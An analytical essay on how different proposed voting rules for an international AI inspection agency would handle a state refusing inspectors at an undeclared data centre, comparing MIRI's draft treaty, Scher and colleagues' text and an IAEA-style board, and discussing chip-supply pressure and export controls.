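Suppose satellite images and electricity records lead an agency's analysts to an undeclared data centre in the United States. The American government says the site is military and refuses to admit inspectors. The table applies three sets of voting rules to the dispute: those in MIRI's book draft, those in the later text by Scher and colleagues, and those of a board like the nuclear inspectorate's.

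| | MIRI's book draft | Scher and colleagues | Board like the IAEA's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voters | 15 council members | United States and China | 35 board members |
| Decision | Order an inspection | Order an inspection | Report the refusal to the Security Council |
| Votes needed | 8 in favour | Both | More for than against |
| Example | 9 for, 3 against, 3 abstaining | 1 for, 1 against | 17 for, 6 against, 12 abstaining |
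| Result | Approved | Blocked | Approved |

Abstentions matter most under MIRI's draft. If two of the nine supporters abstained instead, the request would get seven votes and fail, although only three governments had opposed it. The United States would be allowed to vote on its own case, and it could block the inspection by persuading seven of the other 14 members not to support it. Some of those members would buy American chips or rely on American troops. On the nuclear board, a nervous government can abstain without blocking the decision. The board reported Syria to the Security Council in 2011 with the votes of 17 of its 35 members, fewer than half.

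Once the council had approved the inspection, the United States would have 24 hours to open the site. If it still refused, the council could call for sanctions, but members would have to impose them on the world's largest economy. The draft also lets states use force as a last resort, but few governments would risk attacking a country with nuclear weapons. An undeclared building would also not by itself be credible evidence that someone was developing superintelligence.

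Under Scher and colleagues' text, the American objection would block an inspection even if the council had grown to 15 members and the other 14 wanted it. But China would still have its own intelligence and could threaten to leave the agreement and resume large-scale training. This threat might work better than a finding by the council, because the United States would lose the Chinese restraint it had joined the agreement to obtain. Brazil or Kenya could not make a similar threat.

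The nuclear-style board can report the refusal, but the Security Council can order action only with nine votes and no veto. If the United States cast the only vote against, a 14 to 1 vote would fail. But any nine members can put the subject on the agenda, and the United States could not veto that decision, so it might have to defend its refusal in public. The UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council recommends a peaceful settlement, but the Council has rarely applied that rule, and it does not cover binding orders such as sanctions.

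If the site were in China, the votes would work the same way. If it were in Japan or India, which have no veto, the Council could act unless a permanent member protected the accused state, as Russia protected Syria.

### Why the nuclear comparison fails here

Inspectors would stay outside the American data centre under all three rules. The nuclear system avoids this problem by placing the heaviest obligations on less powerful states. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the five recognized nuclear powers do not have to open all their plants to inspectors, and all five have an interest in stopping other countries from building nuclear weapons. An AI inspectorate would have to do most of its work in the United States and China, so it would mainly be inspecting the states with the most influence over it.

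A majority of members might also lack much of the information the agency needed. In 1993, American satellite images helped the nuclear inspectors identify suspect buildings in North Korea. If the United States hid a site, the best intelligence on it would probably come from China, and American diplomats would call it biased. The chemical weapons investigators could work without entering Syria because they could examine victims, soil and weapon fragments outside the country. A training run leaves much less evidence, even in the finished model. Electricity records and former employees would help, but a majority would still find it easier to give the agency a new power than to supply the information needed to use it.

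The small number of leading states could also make agreement easier. If the United States and China both wanted inspections, the two countries could cover a large part of the world's training capacity before anyone else joined. They might then extend the agency's powers to smaller countries that had no seat on its council. The agency would then grow quickly, and countries with little AI would have the strongest grounds to object.

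### Pressure through the chip supply

A coalition that controlled the supply of advanced chips could pressure outside countries without needing their consent. Belfield's plan to sell chips only to compliant countries relies on this control. American companies design most of the leading chips, a Taiwanese company makes most of them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only seller of the machines that print the finest circuits. A country without a chip industry would have few other suppliers.

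American policy towards China shows what such pressure can achieve. On 16 November the United States tightened its restrictions again, extending them to overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent said that China had ordered few of the second-tier Nvidia chips it may still buy because it was trying to build its own, and that it was "probably many years behind". He had an interest in presenting the policy as a success. Asia Times (2026) reports that the prevailing view in China is that more restrictions will push companies towards self-sufficiency. Both could be right, since restrictions can slow a country down for years and still give it a reason to stop depending on foreign suppliers.

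Such pressure also works slowly. Suppose a country has been doubling its stock of chips every year and its suppliers cut it off. It keeps the chips it has, but after one year it has half as many as it had planned, and after two years a quarter. This would seriously damage its AI industry, but it would not get inspectors into a hidden data centre in time to stop a two-week training run.

Other countries could not easily use the chip supply against the United States. The Netherlands signed the September statement and could in theory withhold ASML's machines, but the company needs American components, and Taiwan depends on American military support. An effective coalition would therefore need American leadership, and Trump opposes strong regulation of AI. A later president might disagree, but the agency's influence would then depend on American export licences, much as the widest inspections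 in Iran depended on a deal that Trump abandoned in 2018. If Chinese chips became good enough in the meantime, countries that failed the agency's tests could buy from China instead.
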